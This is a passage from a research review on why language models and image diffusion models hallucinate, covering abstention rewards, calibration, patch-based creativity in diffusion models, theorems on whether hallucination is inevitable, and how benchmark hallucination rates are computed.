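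Some researchers adjust the reward to prevent collapse. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) first estimates the model's chance of answering each training question correctly, then gives a smaller reward for abstaining when that chance is higher. Abstaining earns a basic reward of 0.2 if the estimate is 80%, and 0.9 if it is 10%. A further penalty changes during training to stop the model from settling on one behaviour.

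Che and colleagues prefer to take the decision away from the model. It answers every question during training and also reports a confidence $c$, which earns

$$1-(Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An honest report pays best. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 earns 0.76 on average and reporting 1 earns 0.6. After training, a separate program withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. In their experiments this improved accuracy and calibration, and the models also answered more questions.

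### Errors that scoring does not explain

Benchmark scores can't explain the errors of a model that has only gone through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues accept this in the first half of their account. The tendency to answer everything also seems to begin before reinforcement learning. Before they received any reward, the models Shi and colleagues used abstained on average on at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions. Accuracy scoring removed a habit of abstaining that was already weak.

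Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on right answers without reinforcement learning, the model never abstained, and its hallucination rate without documents rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. This method doesn't score guesses, so the example answers are the likelier cause, as in the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues. Teaching a model to abstain therefore requires suitable examples as well as suitable scores.

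It is also unclear how much public benchmarks influence developers. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but says they motivate developers to build models that guess. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so a company can accept a lower benchmark score. A developer who rewards only right answers to mathematics problems also creates an incentive to guess, even without any leaderboard in mind. Outsiders can't tell how much such rewards contribute to hallucination in commercial models unless companies publish the ones they use.

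### What abstention costs users

An assistant that abstains too readily is of little use. When Wei and colleagues gave abstention a score of 0 in training, Qwen answering without documents lost about a third of its right answers. Its accuracy of 18.6% was even lower than the 22.7% it had before training. Wei and colleagues reply that in law and medicine a fabricated answer does far more harm than an abstention. This is a good reason for a high threshold in those fields, but someone trying to remember the title of an old film may prefer a guess that has a 20% chance of being right.

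Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, and that this harm varies too much between users and tasks for a benchmark to measure. With an open rubric, whoever writes the question chooses the threshold. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are not the only possible responses. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. It could give the film title and say that it is a guess, so the user would still get the answer. Most of the experiments described here score such a response as either an answer or an abstention, so they probably exaggerate how much information a model must withhold to avoid hallucinating.

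### Runs that differ only in the score for abstaining

The paired runs in *TruthRL* are the best available evidence for this view. They show that changing the score for abstaining can greatly change how often a model hallucinates. However, both models were small and already post-trained, the questions were short, and the comparison used only one penalty.

A stronger test would train several copies of one large pretrained model on the same questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers, and state the penalty in the prompt for half the copies. If incentives are the main problem, each copy given the penalty should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by that penalty, and so keep most of its right answers above the threshold. If the models can't assess their own answers, a higher penalty should remove right and wrong answers in similar proportions, or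 push the model towards declining everything.

Researchers could also separate the two causes in existing models. They could ask each of the four models from the open-rubric experiment to answer every question and state its confidence, then have a program withhold answers below a confidence cut-off. If this earned a clearly positive score at a penalty of 3, the models' stated confidence would be reliable enough to decide when to abstain, and the original failure would lie in not using it. If no cut-off scored better than always abstaining, the stated confidence would be too unreliable for that decision, and changing the rubric alone would not help.

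## Whether image generators invent and err for the same reason

Image generators can produce convincing portraits of people who don't exist, but they can also produce hands with six fingers. The simplest ones don't have to recall facts such as birthdays, and they have no option to answer "I don't know" that training could penalise, so several explanations of hallucination in language models cannot apply to them. This makes them good for testing whether a network's preference for some functions over others can produce both useful novelty and errors.

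### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program takes a clean picture $x$ and adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to every pixel, which gives a noisy picture $y$. The network receives $y$ and outputs a guess $f(y)$ at the clean picture. The loss is the average of

$$\|x - f(y)\|^2$$

over many pictures and noise levels. When the noise is heavy, many clean pictures could lie behind it, and the guess with the lowest loss is a blurry average of them.

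To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step it lowers the noise level from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ and moves the image part of the way towards the network's current guess:

$$y' = f(y) + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,\bigl(y - f(y)\bigr)$$

Lowering the noise by 10% therefore moves the image 10% of the way towards the guess $f(y)$. The early steps settle the broad layout, and the later steps fill in the fine detail. Researchers call the direction $(f(y)-y)/\sigma^2$ the score. If $f$ is the best possible guess, the score points towards more probable noisy images.

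### Why a perfect fit only copies

For a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the function with the lowest possible loss has an exact formula:

$$f^*(y) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The formula averages the training pictures, giving more weight to those closer to $y$. Suppose there are only two training pictures, each a single pixel, one black (−1) and one white (1). If $y = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the white picture gets a weight of 60%. When $\sigma$ has fallen to 0.2, the same $y$ gives it a weight of 99.995%. The closer an image comes to one training picture, the more strongly the formula pulls it toward that picture, so the process ends at an exact copy.

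*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) concludes that any originality must come from the network's failure to reach its training objective. A classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and still do well on new pictures, but a diffusion model that fits perfectly can't produce anything new. Failure alone is not enough, however. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) separates novelty (outputs are not copies) from fidelity (outputs match the true distribution of pictures). The puzzle is why networks fail in a way that gives both.

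### When copying gives way to invention

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of celebrity faces, then had both generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 faces per set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training faces but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that were in neither set, so what they had learned no longer depended on which photographs they were trained on.

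This agreement is weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) repeated the experiment with two sets of 30,000 faces, and a simple linear formula predicted much of each output. The formula uses only the average picture and the covariance, which describes how pixels vary together. Both are almost the same in any two large random samples. When the researchers divided the photographs so that these statistics differed, the networks agreed much less. Two networks can therefore agree partly because their training sets have similar coarse statistics, whether or not either network has learned the finer structure of a face.

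Copying depends on the length of training as well as the number of pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey faces and checked their outputs during training. They counted an output as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training picture as from the second nearest. In a network with 4 million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many faces there were. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training face, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping between these two points gives good new pictures, and the interval grows with the dataset.

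Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later with large datasets even when the network uses every picture at every training step, so the delay is not only due to the network seeing each picture less often. Their explanation is that the ideal function has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and an irregular part specific to the training set. Networks learn smooth functions faster, so they generalise before they memorise, the reverse of the order in grokking. If the training set is too large for the network's capacity, the network should never copy it, however long it trains.

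Marion and Wu confirmed the delay on CIFAR-10 with networks of up to 201 million weights. Larger networks began to copy sooner, but their best pictures before that point were also better, so a simple ratio of capacity to data can't explain both results. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big models rarely copy because training stops long before they would start. They think the open question is what a network learns before copying begins, and why its pictures look real.

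### Pictures assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli offer an answer for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. These networks have two restrictions. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and the same rule applies everywhere (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli worked out the lowest-loss function that obeys both. Apart from a rescaling, the guess for pixel $i$ is

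$$f(y)_i = \sum_p w_p\, c_p, \qquad w_p \propto e^{-\|y_{(i)}-p\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $y_{(i)}$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, $p$ runs over all patches of that size in the training pictures, and $c_p$ is the central pixel of $p$. The formula is the same as for copying, except that it copies patches instead of whole pictures. Distant parts of an image can end up matching patches from different training pictures, so the result is a new mosaic.

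For example, suppose the training set contains one all-black and one all-white picture, and patches are 3 by 3 pixels. An unrestricted model could generate only those two pictures. The restricted model can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. It can generate broad stripes, because a black pixel at the edge of a stripe has six black pixels in its patch and three white ones. It can't generate a lone white pixel on black. The number of permitted pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

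Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula by giving it and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the outputs. They had to measure the patch size from the trained networks at each noise level, but they adjusted nothing else. On four datasets of small images, the median $r^2$ (the share of variation in the network's output that the formula accounts for) was between 0.89 and 0.96.

The same locality produces errors. In the late steps, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so pixels further apart than that become part of a sleeve or trouser leg without any information about how many sleeves or legs the garment already has. Networks trained on pictures of clothing generated trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula predicted these mistakes when given the same starting noise.

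Many image generators also contain attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another and so violate the theory's main assumption. For one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's formula had a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying formula. The network's output often looked like the predicted mosaic turned into a more coherent object. The theory therefore describes part of what these networks do, but not the effect of attention.

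### Whether locality is enough

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue that networks come to rely on nearby pixels because of the statistics of their training images. On this account, the data explain that reliance more than the architecture does.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) find both accounts insufficient. They trained variants of the U-Net, a convolutional design, on the same 1,000 faces. The U-Net's pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so adding more of them widens the region each output pixel depends on.

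| Network | Generated pictures |
| --- | --- |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies |
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted |
| Standard, with fewer channels | Blurred |
| Standard, with the image edges joined up | Facial features not tied to their usual positions |

The data were identical, so they can't explain the differences. The last two networks have the same patch size as the standard one, so locality can't fully explain them either. Levine and Weiss also built patches into a different kind of model, based on polynomials, and it still failed to produce good new faces. They conclude that diffusion models succeed only when the architecture's biases match the pictures. Like the explanation of generalisation through short descriptions, this is a claim about both networks and the world. The experiment used few pictures, which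 made copying and distortion unusually easy to provoke, so it gives clearer evidence that architecture matters than of how much it matters at full scale.

### Pictures that fall between clusters

A generated portrait of an imaginary person makes no claim, so it can't be false. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "hallucination" for an output that has practically no chance of occurring in the training distribution. A hand with seven fingers is a hallucination in this sense, but a new face with ordinary features is not.

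Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 single numbers in three tight clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, yet some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell in the gaps between clusters. The researchers call this mode interpolation. It became rarer with more training data and more denoising steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer values fell between it and the second.

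The example with one black and one white pixel shows how a bias towards smooth functions causes interpolation. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the ideal guess jumps from almost exactly −1 at $y = -0.05$ to almost exactly 1 at $y = 0.05$. A network with this bias learns a gentler slope, so near $y = 0$ it outputs grey, which is in neither training picture. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the true one for their clusters, the interpolation disappeared.

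*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) adds that the sampling procedure affects hallucination. DDIM, a common method, adds no noise after the start, so an image near the midpoint between two clusters can get stuck there. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step, which can push the image out.

Interpolation is a less certain explanation for extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands, and it generated hands with missing or extra fingers. But they did not show that these hands lie between clusters of normal ones, and *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes mode interpolation as an initial hypothesis. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that increasing the number of steps from 25 to 100 often failed to correct the number of fingers, although it worked on simpler artificial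 data. Locality could also cause these mistakes. If it is the main cause, letting distant parts of the hand influence one another in the late steps should help more than adding steps.

Interpolation can also be useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some interpolations produce wanted combinations of attributes that no training picture contains. Whether the result is an invention or an error depends on whether the combination is acceptable, which the smoothness of the learned function doesn't determine.

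Aithal and colleagues could often detect hallucinations from how the network's guess at the final picture changed during sampling. The guess settled down for normal outputs but kept fluctuating for hallucinations. A filter based on this variance removed 95–96% of hallucinations in the artificial datasets and kept 95–98% of the good outputs. On about 130 pictures of hands that the researchers labelled themselves, it removed 80% of the malformed hands and kept 81% of the good ones, which would reduce the malformed share of the sample from 31% to about 10%.

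### What carries over to text

Language models face the same paradox in principle. A model that only recites its training texts would achieve the lowest possible loss on them, so a model that writes new sentences has also fitted its data imperfectly. The image experiments show more exactly than any experiment on text that a single bias can produce both novelty and errors. Building images from patches produces both new pictures and errors such as trousers with three legs, much as out-of-context reasoning produces both true and false inferences.

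A sixth finger breaks a pattern, because nearly every hand in the training pictures has five. Its closest equivalent in text is a spelling or grammar mistake, which modern language models rarely make. An invented birthday is a different kind of error because it breaks no pattern. Among text errors, the three-legged trousers most resemble the trigram model's confusion of "her mind" and "his mind", where the word that would have settled the matter was also outside the text the model could use. The patch theory therefore supports the idea that an unsuitable architecture causes errors, but it is not evidence about arbitrary facts.

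A prompt could introduce such facts, for example by asking for a picture of the church in a particular small village. The generator may produce a handsome church that looks nothing like the real one. None of these experiments tested such requests. A diffusion model also has no built-in way to abstain, because sampling always ends in a picture. Developers can discard pictures afterwards, as Aithal and colleagues did, but that filter detects instability, so it would probably accept the wrong church if the network's guess had settled on it early.

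## Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every language model gives wrong answers in some possible world, and concluded that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models. A year later, Kalai and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement of their preprint that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

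The disagreement over whether hallucination is unavoidable is smaller than it looks, because people often conflate three claims. The first is that no computer program can answer every question correctly. The second is that a model able to produce every true statement must also produce some false ones. The third is that a model must state falsehoods even when it is free to say "I don't know". Only the third claim would make hallucination, meaning a confidently stated falsehood, unavoidable.

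### A world in which every model errs

Xu and colleagues describe a world by a function that gives the one right answer to every possible input. A model hallucinates in that world if, at every stage of its training, there is some input for which its answer differs from the right one. They then use a diagonal argument, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are too large to list. A small example has three models and three yes-or-no questions:

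| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Right answer | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so model A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training. The list can contain every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, which includes all current models.

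With open-ended answers, the construction can also make every model err infinitely often. The right answer to question 10, for example, only has to differ from the first ten models' answers. Each model is then wrong on the question that matches its position in the list and on every later question.

The right answers in this world are computable, so some program that is not on the list gets all of them right. The proof also constructs the world from the models' answers, choosing right answers that contradict them. It shows that for every model there is a world in which the model errs, but not that we live in such a world. The theorem applies equally to a pocket calculator, which errs in a world where the right answer to 2 + 2 is defined as 5. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but the real world contains no mechanism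 that sets the right answers to contradict whatever a model outputs.

Some real problems cannot be solved by any program. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use the halting problem as their example in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. The problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a model that always answers yes or no were wrong in only finitely many cases, a lookup table could correct those, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem. Every such model is therefore wrong in infinitely many cases.

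That proof applies only to models that always answer. A cautious model could run the program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never state a falsehood. A model can also decline tasks that are possible but take too long. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of $n$ characters from a two-letter alphabet, which for $n = 30$ means more than a billion strings.

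### How often the errors occur

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can err on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3 and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards errs on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

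Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given suitable algorithms, enough good training data and some advance knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithms, not the diagonal argument.

This is a convincing reply to the diagonal argument, but it is less encouraging than it seems. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the pattern of right answers, so in the worst case a question missing from the training data could have any answer. "Enough" data must therefore cover nearly everything users are likely to ask. The singleton argument suggests that real training data fall well short of this for details such as birthdays.

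Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the theorems of Xu and colleagues but thinks their definitions are too restrictive. He doesn't regard every error as a hallucination, and imagines a tester who rejects any answer to 1 + 1. If the model outputs 2, the tester insists on 3, and if the model is retrained to output 3, the tester wants 4. The tester rejects even "I don't know", so calling these errors hallucinations gives us no information about the model.

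He also objects that a question can have many acceptable answers, and that "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong. Finally, he argues that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many possible questions, and a large enough training set could contain them all. This is correct in theory, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ inputs of 100 tokens, far too many for any real training set. A model therefore can't be wrong on infinitely many questions, but this gives no practical way to avoid errors.

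### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu nevertheless agrees that hallucination is inevitable, for a different reason. He starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other without assumptions about the problems it will face. Suppose a world consists of the answers to three yes-or-no questions, and a model has learned two of them. Two worlds fit what it has learned, one where the third answer is yes and one where it is no. Any answer the model gives to the third question is right in one world and wrong in the other.

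A model can do better than this if new questions resemble those in training. Bowen Xu calls this setting a closed world, and agrees that more data can make hallucination rare there. But he thinks a generally intelligent system must work in an open world, where time, space and the range of tasks have no limit and past patterns may stop holding. His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed as usual on the day the farmer kills it.

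He distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. False memorisation contradicts a fact in the training data, and developers can in principle correct it because the data contains a finite number of facts. False generalisation extends a pattern to a case where it doesn't hold, and he considers it inevitable because no finite experience can rule it out.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those in which the past is no guide to the future. If real data favour short descriptions, as on the simplicity view, we can learn little from the theorem about how often a model will err in practice. The open-world argument doesn't depend on equal weights, but it shows only that a learner has no guarantee of being right. That doesn't mean the learner must present its predictions as certain, and a wrong prediction presented as only probable is not a hallucination.

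Bowen Xu replies that abstaining would mean giving up generalisation. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that $x \times 2 = x + x$ should not say "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. This is a good objection to a model that declines every question whose answer it hasn't memorised, but a model could work out 1 × 2 and still decline to give a stranger's birthday.

### Why valid output is always achievable

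Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, reached a much more optimistic result. In their theory, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. Later researchers have used it for the set of all true statements, so that any string outside the set is a hallucination. An algorithm and an adversary play the following game:

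1. Both have a numbered list of possible languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly chooses one of them, $K$.
2. At each turn, the adversary reveals a string from $K$. It must eventually reveal every string in $K$.
3. The algorithm then outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells it whether the string belongs to $K$.

The algorithm succeeds if, after some finite number of turns, everything it outputs belongs to $K$.

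Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that naming $K$ is impossible for most interesting lists. Producing strings from $K$ can be far easier. Suppose every language on the list is a sequence of whole numbers with equal steps, and the adversary reveals 3 and 7. The step could be 4, 2 or 1, but 11, 15 and 19 belong to $K$ in each case, so the algorithm can output them without determining which sequence is $K$.

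Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for every numbered list. Their algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical language on the list. A language is critical if it contains every string revealed so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Suppose the list is (1) all positive whole numbers, (2) multiples of 3, (3) even numbers and (4) multiples of 4, and $K$ is the even numbers.

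| Revealed so far | Critical languages | Smallest new number in the last one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1, 2 | 3 (wrong) |
| 12, 8 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 (right) |
| 12, 8, 2 | 1, 3 | 4 (right) |

At the first turn, the even numbers are not critical because they don't lie inside the multiples of 3. The number 8 then rules out the multiples of 3.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Only finitely many languages come before $K$ on the list. If one of them lacks a string in $K$, the adversary eventually reveals that string, which rules the language out. Once all such languages are ruled out, every earlier language that remains contains all of $K$, so $K$ is critical and stays critical. Any critical language later in the list must be a subset of $K$. The last critical language is therefore either $K$ or a subset of it, so all its strings are valid. For an infinite list, the algorithm considers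 only the first $t$ languages at turn $t$, which is enough once $t$ reaches the position of $K$.

The theorem guarantees that errors eventually stop, but gives no bound on how long this takes. The algorithm also cannot detect when it has made its last error. The proof assumes that every revealed string is valid, whereas real training text contains falsehoods.

### The conflict between breadth and validity

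At the second turn in the example, the algorithm chose from the multiples of 4, so it could not have produced the other half of the even numbers. With an infinite list, it may have to keep narrowing its output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether an algorithm could avoid errors without this loss of breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that it cannot for most lists. They define breadth as the ability to output every string in $K$ that the algorithm has not been trained on.

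A simple list shows the difficulty. It contains the set of all integers and, for every $n$, the set of integers from $-n$ upwards. The algorithm can always produce valid output by naming a number larger than any revealed so far. If it must also have breadth, the adversary can reveal numbers from −1 upwards until the algorithm can output all the remaining ones and nothing else. The algorithm must reach this point, because $K$ could be exactly the set of integers from −1 upwards. The adversary then reveals −2 and continues with numbers from −2 upwards until the same thing happens, then reveals −3, and so on.

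If this goes on forever, the adversary reveals every integer, so $K$ is the set of all integers. But the algorithm was unable, infinitely often, to output most of the negative integers. An algorithm that allows all negative integers from the start avoids this problem but makes mistakes if $K$ is one of the smaller sets.

Kalavasis and colleagues' general proof uses the older result that naming $K$ is impossible for most lists. If an algorithm could output every valid string and no others, one could name $K$ by testing which strings the algorithm can output. The proof covers all models that write one token at a time, including those that use a code interpreter.

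Breadth in this sense is a strict requirement because it depends on whether a model can output a string at all, however small the probability. Ordinary language models give every token a probability above zero, so without restrictions on sampling they can output any string, true or false. Such a model counts as hallucinating even if it produces a falsehood only once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A useful assistant also doesn't need to be able to state every truth. Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that, for any numbered list, eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of $K$. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may reveal the other half.

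Labelled falsehoods remove the conflict between breadth and validity. Telling the algorithm that −8 is not in $K$, for example, rules out the set of all integers and leaves only a few possible starting points. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both true and false examples, the two are compatible for every numbered list. They see this as a reason to use human feedback in post-training, since it can identify false statements as well as true ones.

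### Languages that require a certain rate of error

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, changed the game so that errors never have to stop. They limit only the long-run share of turns on which the algorithm is wrong:

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{\text{errors in the first } t \text{ turns}}{t} \le \beta$$

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some collections of languages, an algorithm can achieve a long-run error rate of zero but can't stop making errors. For instance, an algorithm that errs only at turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in the first million turns, and its long-run rate is zero. For every $\beta$ above zero, there is a collection for which the lowest achievable rate is exactly $\beta$. In another collection, the adversary can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

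These results concern only uncountable collections, those whose members can't all be put in a numbered list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm handles all the others. Arbitrary facts can produce uncountable collections. For example, if infinitely many people could each have any birthday, the possible combinations of birthdays would be uncountable, by Cantor's argument. The adversary can leave each birthday open until the algorithm has guessed, and then choose a different date. Real populations are finite, so this is only an analogy for the problem of strangers' birthdays. The hierarchy does not estimate the hallucination rate of any real model.

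### What declining requires

Not every model must state falsehoods. A database program that returns checked records and otherwise says "I don't know" can avoid doing so. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model which answers even one question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world, but that world need not be ours. The calibration bound doesn't rule out declining either, since it doesn't cover models that decline far more often than their training text does.

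However, a model that always declines is useless, and one that declines selectively has to judge which of its answers are wrong. If a well-calibrated model answers only when it is at least 99% sure, up to 1% of its answers will still be false. To state no falsehoods, it would have to answer only when it was certain, which would exclude most of what people ask. Guo and Li showed with their membership-testing theorem that limited memory is a further obstacle. In practice, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions on SimpleQA and still made many errors.

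Learning to recognise falsehoods from true examples alone can be impossible. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that receives true statements and must eventually decide whether a model's possible outputs include any false ones. The paper proves that this is exactly as hard as naming $K$. In the example with integers, if a model can output any integer, a detector that has seen only valid numbers can't tell whether the negative ones still missing are false or just haven't come up yet. Detection becomes possible for every numbered list if the detector also receives labelled falsehoods.

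The detector in this theorem has to assess every output a model could produce, which is harder than assessing one answer. A model that declines to answer doubtful questions can therefore avoid many errors without solving the detection problem. Kalai and colleagues are right that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but their argument doesn't show how low the hallucination rate can go while a model remains useful.

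### Search and verification

The impossibility results depend on assumptions that search or verification can change.

| Result | Main assumptions | With search or verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every model errs in some world (Xu and colleagues) | Any computable set of right answers is possible, and the model learns only from examples | Does not apply if the tool supplies other information about the right answers |
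| Every model errs on infinitely many halting questions (Mohsin and colleagues) | The model must answer yes or no | Computing tools don't remove the limit, but the model can decline |
| Full breadth requires errors (Kalavasis and colleagues) | All examples are true, and they can't reveal which language is $K$ | Still applies with a code interpreter, but not with labelled falsehoods |
| Detection is as hard as naming $K$ (Karbasi and colleagues) | The detector sees only true examples | Does not apply if a verifier labels falsehoods |

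The open-world argument is not in the table because it is a philosophical argument and not a theorem about a defined class of models.

Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for individual models does not apply to models that consult outside knowledge, because these receive information about the right answers beyond their training examples. This information helps only if what the model finds depends on what is true. The diagonal argument still applies to a model with a fixed file of text, because the two together are a larger program. Even with search, some questions remain unanswerable because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the information may be unavailable or the question ambiguous.

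Verification can do more in fields with exact rules. A system that shows users only proofs accepted by the proof checker Lean, and otherwise declines, will never present a faulty proof as correct, provided that Lean works properly and the formal statement matches the question. It will still leave some questions unanswered. Bowen Xu objects that a detector trained to catch hallucinations must itself generalise to new cases, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the model. That is a fair concern about trained detectors, but Lean applies fixed rules instead of generalising from examples. A system asked for a stranger's birthday must find a reliable record of the date, or decline if it can't.

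## Whether newer models hallucinate less

Developers have made language models larger, trained them to reason at length before answering and connected them to web search. The explanations of hallucination differ on which of these changes should reduce it. The predictions below follow naturally from each explanation, though its proponents have not always made them.

| Explanation | Larger model | Long reasoning | Web search |
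| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for simple functions | Better on average, no prediction for rare facts | No prediction | No prediction |
| Distance from training data | Little help unless the data grow too | Little help on unfamiliar questions | Helps by supplying what training lacked |
| Arbitrary facts | No help with facts the data never state | No help | Helps if someone has published the fact |
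| Limited memory | Fewer errors | Little help | Helps |
| False associations | Possibly more errors on rare facts that resemble common ones | No clear prediction | Helps unless an association overrides the page |
| Unused or unassessed knowledge | Little help | Helps | Helps only if the model uses what it finds |
| Rewards for guessing | No direct effect | More guessing if training rewards only right answers | Helps, but the model still guesses when a search fails |

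### What the hallucination rate divides by

Many published figures come from a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

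$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so a model can know a great deal and still have a very high rate.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a good example. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives it an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore failed to give a fully right answer to 43% of the questions, and 86% of 43% is 37%. The same wrong answers yield three different rates:

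| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions not answered correctly | 37 / 43 | 86% |
| Questions answered either right or wrong | 37 / 94 | 39% |
| All questions | 37 / 100 | 37% |

The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 57 − 37 = 20 here.

Journalists sometimes confuse the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about the company's tests, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The rate cannot be that high under this definition, because the model answered more than half of the questions correctly.

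The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. GPT-5, tested in late 2025, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose by 5 percentage points, but the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by 12. Most users would care more about the share of all questions. The hallucination rate is better for judging whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, but it covers a different set of questions for each model, and those questions are harder on average for models that know more.

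### Larger models know more but may still guess

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in longer conversations. Each began with one of 950 questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and another language model then asked two follow-up questions. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if its reference was wrong or did not support it. For programming, the judge assessed each response as a whole, looking for invented packages and functions.

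This definition is stricter than the one used for short questions, because a true claim fails if its cited source doesn't support it. The percentages below, which are averages over the four fields, therefore don't measure how often the models stated falsehoods.

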